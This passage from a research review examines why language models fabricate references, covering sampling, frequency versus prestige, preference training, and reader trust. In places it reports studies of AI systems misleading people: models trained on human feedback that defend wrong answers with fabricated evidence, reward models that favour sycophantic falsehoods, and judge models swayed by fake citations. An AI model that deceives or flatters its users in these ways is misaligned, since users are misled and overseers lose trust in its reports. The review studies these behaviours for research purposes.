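The year was the only field whose accuracy was unrelated to citations. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a subject was most active and picks a year from that period. A simpler explanation is that the prompt steered the model toward 2023, since it asked for recent papers and included a sample record with that date. All four of the faulty records that Niimi examines most closely are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. A journal named in a sample record could distort a count of venues in the same way.

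The prompt also told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure. In one invented reference, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", it gave no volume or page numbers but still named *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. One of the invented citations from NeurIPS lists the same journal for a paper by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal is highly ranked and publishes many papers, so either prestige or frequency could explain why it appeared twice.

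### How sampling can exaggerate a common name

The way a model chooses words can exaggerate small differences in how often journals appear in its training text. Its fabricated references can therefore name prestigious journals more often than real references on the same subject do.

At each step, the model gives every possible next word a probability, and a setting called temperature controls the choice between them. If option *i* has probability pᵢ, then at temperature T its chance of selection is

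qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature 1, each option's chance of being picked equals its original probability. Lower temperatures shift probability from unlikely options to likely ones.

Suppose a model gives one journal a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each, matching their shares of real references. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The leading journal then gets 0.09 / (0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or about 56%, and the others get about 6% each. If the model always picks the most likely option, the leading journal gets 100%.

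An audit at temperature 0.5 would find the most frequent journal at almost twice its real rate. If that journal were also the most prestigious of the eight, the results would skew toward prestige, even though frequency alone caused the skew. If it were instead a huge journal that accepts most submissions, the same effect would skew the results away from prestige.

Models write a journal's name in pieces, whereas the example treats it as a single choice. Suppose the journal with 30% is *Nature* and the other seven all begin with "Journal of". The first word then has a 30% chance of being "Nature" and a 70% chance of being "Journal". A temperature of 0.5 now cuts *Nature*'s share to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, and a model that always took the most likely word would never name it. Some of the most prestigious journals have short, distinctive names, such as *Science* and *Cell*, while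 many ordinary ones share their opening words. Sharpening can therefore make prestigious journals less likely to be named even when they are the most common. It would favour generic names like the *Journal of Software Engineering*, which appeared in one of the untraceable references in a NeurIPS paper.

Repeated runs suggest that models invent references by sampling among many options. Naser gave each model every prompt three times. References that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least two. Xu and colleagues found the same contrast, and the references that recurred most often were to famous papers such as "U-Net" and "NeRF". A well-remembered reference is much more likely than the alternatives, so it comes up every time, while an invented title is one of many that would fit.

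The journals given for those invented titles may vary less than the titles, because a subject has far fewer plausible journals than plausible titles. Naser's data could show whether they do. If sampling alone produces a skew, raising the temperature should also weaken it.

### Subjects and years that models remember less well

If models invent references to fill gaps, they should invent more of them on subjects that the training text covers thinly. To test this, Linardon and colleagues chose three mental disorders that have been studied to different degrees, with major depression studied the most and body dysmorphic disorder the least. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, for example, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating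 disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

GPT-4o's memory for journals weakened in the same way. Among the real references, it named the wrong journal in seven of 64 on depression (11%) and ten of 29 on body dysmorphic disorder (34%). However, the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder contained a smaller share of fabricated references than the general one (four of 17 compared with ten of 31), despite its narrower subject. With only one review of each kind, that could easily be chance. The request for at least 20 sources also makes a thinly studied subject harder, because a model soon runs out of papers it has memorised.

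Naser's four fields fall in a similar order. The strict matching rule, which also flags many real papers, classed 26.6% of references as hallucinated in AI and language technology, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate science and 50.1% in structural engineering. AI researchers put much of their work online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. All ten models hallucinated more when asked for recent advances than when asked for important papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Recent papers have had less time to appear in other documents, and some came out after the models' training text was collected.

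Xu and colleagues report an even steeper effect of date. They found that 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. But the model also generates the dates, so the rise reflects the difficulty of recalling recent papers and possibly a tendency to give invented papers recent dates. It doesn't mean that models get nearly every real paper from 2025 wrong.

These results show where models invent references, but not which names they use. Recency may affect the names too. To invent a paper from 2025, a model has to take the authors' names from older text. The most common names there belong to people who have published for many years, while the doctoral students who wrote much of the real work of 2025 hardly appear. Invented references to recent work would then credit established researchers more often than real references do, even if the model had no preference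 for them. This could account for some of the bias toward prolific authors that Zhao and colleagues found. If so, the bias should be strongest in references with the latest dates.

### When a common name displaces the right one

A model may have seen the right name in training and still produce a more common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models from scratch on artificial data. The data contained groups of statements that shared most of their words but ended differently, with one ending two to 100 times as common as the other. They then gave the models the openings that should lead to the rarer ending and counted how often the models produced the common one.

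They divided this error rate by the rate at which the models got the common statements right. The resulting rate, R, followed

R = α log(P / P꜀)

where P is how many times more common the common ending was, and α and P꜀ are constants. Because of the logarithm, going from a ratio of 2 to 20 adds as many errors as going from 5 to 50. Errors also rose when the words that distinguished the two statements made up a smaller part of the text. Every statement in the training data was true, so bad data can't explain the mistakes.

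Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper whose title begins "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The first author is Yi Tay, but the model answered Kaplan, the first author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. Someone checking this answer might well call it borrowed prestige, since it credits a real paper to a more famous person. The researchers attribute the error to the phrase "scaling laws" occurring so often with Kaplan's name that it outweighed the rest of the title. They couldn't count those occurrences, because DeepSeek's training text isn't public.

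In one case Niimi found, several well-known papers seem to have merged. GPT-4.1 credited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Communications of the ACM*. Goodfellow's group did publish "Generative Adversarial Nets" in 2014 and a paper with nearly the same title in that journal in 2020. The second half of the invented title is the subtitle of a famous 2013 review of representation learning by Yoshua Bengio, who is also one of Goodfellow's co-authors, and others. Niimi counted the record as a real paper with errors because it was so close to the 2020 one, but an auditor who required an exact title would have called it fabricated. All its parts are prominent because the model mixed up frequent phrases and names.

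Familiarity with a name can also affect whether a model answers at all. Researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by tracing how internal patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts led to its answers. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of the 2012 paper that introduced AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system. Karpathy didn't write that paper. When they asked for a paper by a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

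The difference came from a group of features that make the model decline to answer. They are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress them, although the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened the familiar-name features, the model declined to answer about him too.

If other models work similarly, they will often refuse requests about obscure researchers and give wrong answers about famous ones. Wrong answers would then be more common for famous people, even if the model knew more about them than about anyone else. The evidence for this is one example from an older model, and the title that model gave belongs to a real paper. The user also supplied the author's name, so the example doesn't show which name a model would choose on its own. Still, it shows that an unfamiliar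 name can prompt a refusal, which would keep some obscure names out of any collection of fabricated references.

### Popular papers before preference training

Some of the earliest evidence comes from models that had no preference training. *Galactica* (2022) describes a family of models that Meta trained mainly on scientific papers. In one test, the models read 1,869 passages from papers outside their training text, each cut off just before a citation, and predicted the cited work. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was right 7.1% of the time, and the largest, with 120 billion, 36.6%.

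The researchers also counted how often each predicted paper and each paper actually cited appeared in the training text. They compared the two sets of counts using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the cited papers appeared fewer than 50 times but only 20% of the predicted ones did, the gap at that count would be 20 percentage points. The smaller models' predictions were more skewed toward popular papers, and the distance shrank as the models grew.

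Human raters can't have caused this bias, because none had compared the models' answers. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to make a model favour popular papers, at least when it is small. But *Galactica* doesn't show which journals a model attaches to the references it invents. In the example prediction the researchers print, a reference consists of only a title and an author's surname.

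The effect of size seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that common facts displaced rare ones more often in larger models. But they tested only cases in which a common statement competed with a similar rare one, while *Galactica* measured all predictions together. A larger model remembers more of the less popular papers, so it has fewer gaps to fill. It could fall back on popular names less often overall and still give the popular name when two papers are easy to confuse. Size has not eliminated popularity bias, since the real papers GPT-4o suggested still leaned strongly toward highly cited ones.

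### Telling frequency from prestige

The most frequent names in training text are usually also the most prestigious ones, so most examples fit both explanations. Telling the explanations apart requires names that are common but not especially prestigious, or the reverse.

| Case | If only frequency matters | If prestige matters as well |
|---|---|---|
| A huge, less selective journal, such as *PLOS ONE* | Invented references name it often | They name it less than its frequency would suggest |
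| A prestigious journal that publishes few papers | They seldom name it | They name it more than its frequency would suggest |
| Two journals equally common on a subject, one of them more prestigious | They name both about equally | They favour the more prestigious one |
| Two equally prestigious journals, one of them free to read | They favour the free one, if more of its text was in the training data | They name both more equally |

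The evidence on authors suggests that frequency matters more than prestige. In Zhao and colleagues' data, authors credited in fabricated references had published far more papers than those in comparable real ones, but had slightly fewer citations per paper. The legal evidence mostly supports this too. Models made fewer errors about cases from the busy Ninth Circuit than about those from the more prestigious D.C. Circuit, and the fewest about Supreme Court cases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also interprets the Supreme Court result as an effect of frequency.

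Journals offer a hint in the other direction, since *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters* ranked lower in GPT-4o's unmatched references than in human reference lists. However, models learn from much more than reference lists. Newspapers, textbooks and university press releases often mention *Nature* and *The Lancet* but seldom mention *Applied Physics Letters*. A journal's frequency in the whole training text may therefore match its prestige more closely than its frequency in reference lists does, so a fair test has to count mentions across all the training text.

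Open access separates the two explanations better, because being free to read doesn't make a journal prestigious. The confirmed references in Naser's test were free to read far more often than papers usually are. A preference for prestige would not obviously produce that difference, but training on whatever text is freely available would. The models with the lowest hallucination rates, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, also had the highest shares of free papers. Naser points out that a model may cite accurately because it trained on more free papers, or it may cite free papers because those are the ones it remembers.

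Even so, the figures cover only papers that exist, so better recall of free papers could explain them, regardless of which names the models use in fabricated references. A better test would compare how often fabricated references name open-access journals with how often real references on the same topics do.

Common and prestigious sources also overlap in training text. Developers rarely publish what they train on, but C4, a large collection of web pages that Google compiled, is public. Its ten largest sites include those of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*, so either frequency or prestige could explain why ChatGPT invents *Guardian* articles. Another is the site of the PLOS journals, which publish all their articles in full for anyone to read, while most subscription journals show the public little more than abstracts. If the amount of text matters most, models should name *PLOS ONE*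 far more often than its reputation would suggest, at least on the biomedical subjects it mostly covers.

No published study seems to have compared frequency and prestige directly for the journals on invented references. It would take an open model whose training text is also public. OLMo and its training collection, Dolma, meet both conditions, and Zhang and colleagues have already used them to confirm that facts common in the text displace rarer ones. A researcher could give the model invented titles, which leave it nothing to recall, and read off the probability it assigns to each journal's full name. Using full names avoids the problem with shared openings such as "Journal of". For each subject, the researcher could then fit

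ln pⱼ = a + b ln fⱼ + c sⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of journal *j*, fⱼ is how often its name appears near that subject in the training text, sⱼ is a measure of its prestige, and a is a constant.

If b is 1 and c is 0, the model reproduces the frequencies. If b is 2, the model exaggerates them, even before sampling, as much as a temperature of 0.5 would. If c is positive, the model favours the more prestigious of two equally common journals.

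Even that wouldn't prove the model learned the preference from raters. People often write that *Nature* is prestigious and rarely write that about *Applied Physics Letters*, so a model could learn from their writing to associate certain journals with important findings. The researcher would need to fit the equation before and after preference training, because only an increase in c could come from the raters.

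## Whether feedback training rewards authoritative-looking references

Well-known names are common in training text, and that alone could put them on invented references. The persuasion account adds a second cause, which is that models learn to name prestigious sources because raters reward answers that do. It depends on four claims:

1. Raters who can't check a reference prefer answers with impressive ones.
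2. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference.
3. Training a model to score well with that reward model makes it supply such references.
4. The model then chooses prestigious names when it knows no real source.

If raters liked all references equally, feedback training would produce more references but wouldn't make the names in them more famous. Nearly all the experiments test whether adding a reference helps an answer, and hardly any compare famous names with obscure ones.

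### Whether people prefer answers with more references

People do seem to prefer answers with more references, though only slightly. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks in spring 2025, they collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models. They then estimated the chance that answer A beats answer B as

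σ(s_A − s_B + β(x_A − x_B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here, s is the general strength of the model that wrote each answer, x is a standardised feature of the answer, such as its number of citations, and β is the weight voters give that feature.

The weight (β) for citations was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead in citations should win about 55% of the time if the two models are equally strong. The weight for length was 0.334, which corresponds to 58%. Longer answers have room for more citations, so part of the citation effect may be a preference for length.

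For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Citations to irrelevant pages won almost as many votes as citations to supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Voters could have followed the links, but apparently few did, or they didn't mind that the pages were irrelevant. The analysis is correlational, so answers with many citations may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

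Answers did slightly better in the votes if they cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok, and slightly worse if they cited Wikipedia. The kinds of source that did better are not especially prestigious, but the categories are too broad to show whether prestige matters. One groups the *New York Times* with Breitbart, and another *Nature* with preprint servers. Many visitors also asked about consumer technology or entertainment, where a forum may be more useful than a journal.

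Raters who can't look anything up are easier to mislead, but they can still recognize some false claims. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, showed crowd-workers two replies to someone who held a false belief. One reply corrected the belief and explained why it was wrong, and the other agreed with it persuasively. Without internet access, the workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. Judging an obscure scientific reference is probably more like those difficult cases.

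### What fake references do to judge models

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models. Researchers can easily test these judge models by adding a fake reference to an answer and leaving the rest alone. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that fabricated citations could make judges less accurate. Ye, Wang and colleagues then tested six judges on 150 pairs of answers. Each judge chose the better answer, then chose again after a language model had added a fake citation to one of the two. Judges' choices also vary at random, so the researchers had them repeat some choices with nothing altered.

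| Judge model | Same choice, nothing altered | Same choice, fake citation added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 points |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 points |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 point |

With only 150 pairs, the last two differences could easily be due to chance. The measure also counts a change in either direction, so some judges may have turned against an answer because of its citation. But in the examples that Ye and colleagues examined, judges openly favoured the answers with citations.

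The fake citations influenced the judges even without a famous name. The template for books used a random surname and initial, and one example credits "Patel, R." with a book on comparing decimals. Book citations and quotations influenced the judges more than web addresses did.

Newer judges have the same weakness. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 500 pairs of answers to questions that tend to attract false answers. They added fabricated citations, institution names and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer in each pair, and left the right answer plain. Their examples of such citations include a study by "Dr. Smith at MIT". Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, about the rate expected by chance.

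Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did when neither answer had citations, but another of their tests gives a rough comparison. It used questions from the same collection, with the wrong answers written to sound confident and the right ones hesitant. The three judges scored 99.0%, 92.4% and 92.8%, so citations misled them far more than a confident tone did.

Warning the judges about fake authority raised their scores to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%. These scores may overstate how well a warning works, because the citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer with citations.

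In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found the opposite when they tried to raise a model's score by adding references. In one attempt, they appended real references from reputable sources on each question's general subject. In another, they spread five to seven references through each answer in a formal academic style, choosing ones that fitted GPT-4's answer to the same question. The score fell by 49% in the first case and 48% in the second, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references "unnecessary".

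The judge's penalty for the references wasn't based on accuracy. In a separate test, Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a different model's answers, and the same judge lowered the score by only 13%.

The questions and judging instructions probably explain much of the conflict. Feuer and colleagues used mostly technical questions, such as how to build a chatbot that reads PDF files, and few people expect a bibliography in response. Both sets of judging instructions they print also ask for concise answers. One citation that appears to support a disputed claim may help an answer, but half a dozen in a programming answer get in the way. None of these experiments covers the situation in which most fabricated references arise, where the user asks for references and an answer without any fails.

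A judge may be influenced by something its explanation doesn't mention. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers with labels describing who had written them. It chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labeled as a human expert's and the second as coming from an unknown source. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the first answer 44% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned the labels. The labels described who wrote the answer rather than a source it cited, but a famous journal's name could also influence a judge without appearing in its explanation.

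### What reward models learn from raters

A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and usually predicts that A will beat B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). Suppose raters choose an answer with a reference over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the answer with the reference higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Invented references raise the score as much as real ones if raters don't notice the difference.

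Sharma and colleagues studied which features of an answer made human raters prefer it, using 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and writing quality, and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The feature labelled "authoritative" measures a confident, commanding tone, so it can't show whether raters rewarded references.

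The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with a false belief above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. So a reward model can favor persuasive falsehoods, at least when they are hard to detect.

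Later work suggests that such preferences vary a good deal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined the preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the effect was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Raters may treat references similarly, rewarding them mainly on questions that call for sources. None of these studies measured how much a reward model raises an answer's score for including a reference, let alone a prestigious one.

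### How a slight preference could become a habit

Even a small bonus can change a model's behaviour a lot. Developers usually penalise the model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With that penalty, the theoretical optimum is

q(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(r(y)/k)

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, r(y) is its score, and k sets the strength of the penalty.

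Suppose 20% of a model's answers contain a reference before training, and a reference adds 0.2 to an answer's reward. If k is 0.1 and the answers are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of including a reference by e², or about 7.4. The share of answers with a reference then rises from 20% to about 65%.

The same calculation applies to names. If raters chose *Nature* over an equally suitable but less prestigious journal 51% of the time, the bonus would be only 0.04, but *Nature*'s share of the references could rise from 10% to about 14%. A study would need roughly 10,000 comparisons to distinguish 51% from an even split. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum and rewards many features at once, so these figures show only that a preference too small for most experiments to detect could still matter.

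There is good evidence that training on approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used human-style feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each result was correct. Training did not make the models better at the tasks, but the share of wrong results that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

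The trained model sometimes defended a wrong answer with selective or fabricated evidence. This is the closest published parallel to an invented reference. However, the evidence concerned a passage the reader could see, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also make up a paper or attribute it to a famous journal.

Training against a reward model doesn't always strengthen the behaviour that the model appears to reward. Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during the full training of Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage began. A reward model that sometimes scores impressive references higher might likewise reduce fabrication overall, if it gives enough weight to accuracy.

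Preference training could also increase fabrication by weakening a model's knowledge. Feuer and colleagues compared three small models before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model. Scores from a judge model rose by 4.6 to 22.8 points, while scores on tests of "world knowledge" fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. If the models had forgotten some papers, they would have more gaps to fill when asked for references. However, the knowledge tests included coding and mathematics, so the losses may be unrelated to remembering papers.

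### Why guessing pays

Grading can encourage a model to invent references even if no one cares how impressive they look. Kalai and colleagues point out that most leading benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore does better by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for a guess is then

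p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points, and a model that is 50% sure loses a point on average by guessing.

Raters who don't check references create an even stronger incentive to guess. Suppose a reference exists with probability p, and the rater catches a fabricated one with probability d. A caught fabrication scores zero, and any other reference scores one point. The model then averages 1 − (1 − p)d points for supplying a reference and zero for answering that it has none. If the rater never checks, d is zero and an invented reference scores as much as a real one.

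A famous name would add to the incentive to guess only if it made raters less likely to catch the fabrication. It could make them less suspicious, but it could also help expose the fabrication, as the novelists' names did for the *Chicago Sun-Times* reading list. So this incentive explains why a model would invent a reference instead of giving none, but not why the invented reference would cite a prestigious journal.

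### Whether models offer references unasked

If training had taught models that references always win approval, they should sometimes add them without being asked. In a control condition, Naser gave all ten models the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication.

But the software counted a citation only if it had at least two of three elements: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. An answer that mentioned "a study in *The Lancet*" would not have counted, although it would have borrowed the journal's authority. The result is evidence against a general habit of adding bibliographies, but training could still affect which references a model gives when asked.

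Research agents, which search for sources and write reports based on them, face that request in almost every task. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) cites a finding that up to 57% of the citations in systems with retrieval are rationalisations after the fact, in which the model writes its answer first and then finds a source to attach. Miroyan and colleagues also saw models with search make up connections between a claim and the page they cited for it. Voters hardly penalised irrelevant citations, so training on their votes could encourage an agent to attach a source to every claim, whether or not it fits. But these citations were mostly links to real pages, and the votes don't show whether people would reward invented sources.

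### Whether prestige earns anything extra

Khurana and colleagues directly tested the effect of prestige in text that models read, not text they write. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, contains about 110,000 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached real or fabricated citations to the claims and compared the results with those for the same claims without citations. The fabricated citations named journals and other venues from four tiers of prestige. Seven models responded to the claims, and a judge model classified each response as factually wrong or not.

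Adding a fictitious citation raised every model's average error rate, but it made little difference whether the cited source was low-tier or as prestigious as Nature. The gap between the prestige tiers with the highest and lowest error rates ranged from 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model, and no model's error rate rose or fell steadily with prestige.

This seems to contradict the persuasion account, but the test could have missed an effect because it appears to combine true and false claims. If a famous journal made a model more likely to accept any claim, the model would make more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones, and the two changes could cancel out. Separate results for true and false claims in each tier would show whether this happened.

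The citations may not have persuaded some of the models at all. All seven made the most errors when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim, which means the citation made them more likely to reject it. The increase ranged from 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, fabricated citations also reduced errors on false claims. These three models apparently became more likely to reject any claim with a fabricated citation. Half the citations came from a different field than the claim, such as a law journal for a medical fact, so there was often good reason to doubt them.

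Prestige might affect which names a model writes even if it doesn't affect how a model responds to citations it reads. The persuasion account requires only that the raters or the reward model favour famous names. AuthorityBench is evidence against this account to the extent that reward models, which are usually built from language models, respond to names as the tested models did. A difference of a point or two would fit within the gaps Khurana and colleagues found, and training might amplify it.

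None of the other experiments replaced a prestigious journal with an obscure one in an otherwise identical answer to see whether the score changed. In Ye and colleagues' test, fake books attributed to unknown authors swayed judges, while in Feuer and colleagues' test, adding reputable sources lowered the score. Yin and colleagues mention MIT in their example but didn't compare it with a less famous university.

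### Before and after preference training

There is reasonable evidence that raters prefer answers with references, except when the references look out of place. It is plausible that reward models learn this preference and that training strengthens it, because both happen with other persuasive features, though not consistently. There is almost no direct evidence that this preference leads models to choose prestigious names, and small models already favoured popular papers without any preference training.

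None of these studies compared the names in a model's fabricated references before and after preference training, which would be the most direct test. Naser tested only finished commercial models, whose developers had already trained them to be helpful assistants. Khurana and colleagues supplied the citations themselves, and Sharma and colleagues tracked agreement with users and did not examine references.

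A first test could use the models that Feuer and colleagues studied, most of which are available to download. Their study compared versions of the same small model before and after direct preference optimisation. Someone could ask both versions for references on the same topics and compare the journals named in the fabricated ones. Small models memorise few papers, so a modest number of requests should produce plenty of fabrications.

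The comparison should also include the original pretrained model. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers before preference training, and some of those examples may cite well-known journals. The model could learn to imitate those citations at that stage.

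## How a cited source changes what readers believe

Anyone who uses a chatbot may have to decide how much to trust an answer with references. Experiments suggest that references make an answer slightly more believable, even though most readers never open them. None of these experiments shows whether a famous source makes an answer more believable than an obscure one does.

### Two experiments from 2024

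In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group of 785 saw the answers with links to references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without links. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

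The links raised the score by 0.091 points, which is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled participants between groups, a gap in trust that large appeared about 3% of the time. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI.

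To see whether bad references created as much trust as good ones, the researchers altered three of the answers shown to each participant in the group with links. In each answer, they replaced one link with one that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.021 points, a difference that chance could explain. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are hallucinated. But they replaced only one link per answer, so an altered answer could still have sound references. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people react when every reference is fabricated.

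An accident in the same experiment supports their conclusion better. Google's answer about fighting inflation cited an article on how governments fight *deflation*, so Li and Aral had to leave it out of the comparison between good and bad links. Yet inflation was one of the three subjects on which links clearly raised trust, even though the article, while real, was the wrong source for the answer.

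In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the cited pages came from a Google search for the answer, while for others they were random pages from other people's questions.

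Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimated that valid citations added 0.39 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, only 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

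Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but chance could easily produce a gap of 0.13 points between groups of this size. They directly compared answers without citations only with answers whose random citations people had checked. The answers with checked citations averaged 7.55, which was slightly but not significantly lower.

The gap between valid and random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it. Participants checked citations this way for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. In the other 90%, valid and random citations looked identical. To lower the whole group's average by 0.27 points, each check of a random citation would have had to lower the score by about 2.7 points. The checked answers averaged 7.55, so without that drop they would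 have averaged more than 10, the top of the scale.

More likely, the people who received random citations happened to be harsher raters. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes ordinary differences between people look more meaningful than they are. This also makes the main result of 0.39 points less certain than it appears.

### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rated answers lower when they had checked the citations. Participants chose whether to check, so checking may have lowered their trust, or distrust may have led them to check. The researchers favour the second explanation, which fits a philosophical account of trust as a willingness not to monitor someone.

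Another of their results supports the same conclusion. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's next few answers any less. If the check had shaken their confidence, they probably would have. But an irrelevant page could still have lowered their opinion of the answer that cited it. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly choose which participants open the sources.

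*PaperTrail* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It describes an interface for asking questions about research papers, which links each claim in an answer to the evidence for it. Twenty-six people used both this interface and an ordinary one, and trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with the new one. So seeing how well the evidence supports an answer can lower trust. But the new interface did not significantly change how much people relied on the model's text, perhaps because they had little time to edit it.

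### A larger experiment found less

The most recent large experiment found no significant difference in trust between chatbot answers shown with source icons and answers shown alone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some screenshots had source icons beneath the answer, some showed how confident the chatbot was, and some showed neither.

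Participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't click the icons, and some may have overlooked them. This makes the test weaker than Li and Aral's, which used working links. Still, it shows how little readers have to go on. Half the answers were wrong, including one that recommended watering a snake plant every day and another that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Participants rated the wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy and the correct ones 3.78. When the researchers revealed which answers were correct, trust in the wrong ones fell sharply, and what had appeared under the answers no longer made a difference.

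### Whether a famous name adds anything

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of prestige by changing only the names of the references in an AI answer. Li and Aral compared answers with and without links, and valid links with invalid ones, but not well-known sites with obscure ones.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) lists a 1951 study by the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss among the earliest work on the credibility of sources. They gave students identical articles credited to different sources. An article about antihistamines, for example, was attributed to either a medical journal or a popular magazine. Right after reading, students were more likely to have moved towards the article's view if they trusted its source. Four weeks later, the difference had disappeared.

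An author's fame can also sway experts. In a study published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the lesser-known author's. These reviewers saw at most one name on the paper they were judging, though, whereas a bibliography lists dozens, and most readers never look at them closely.

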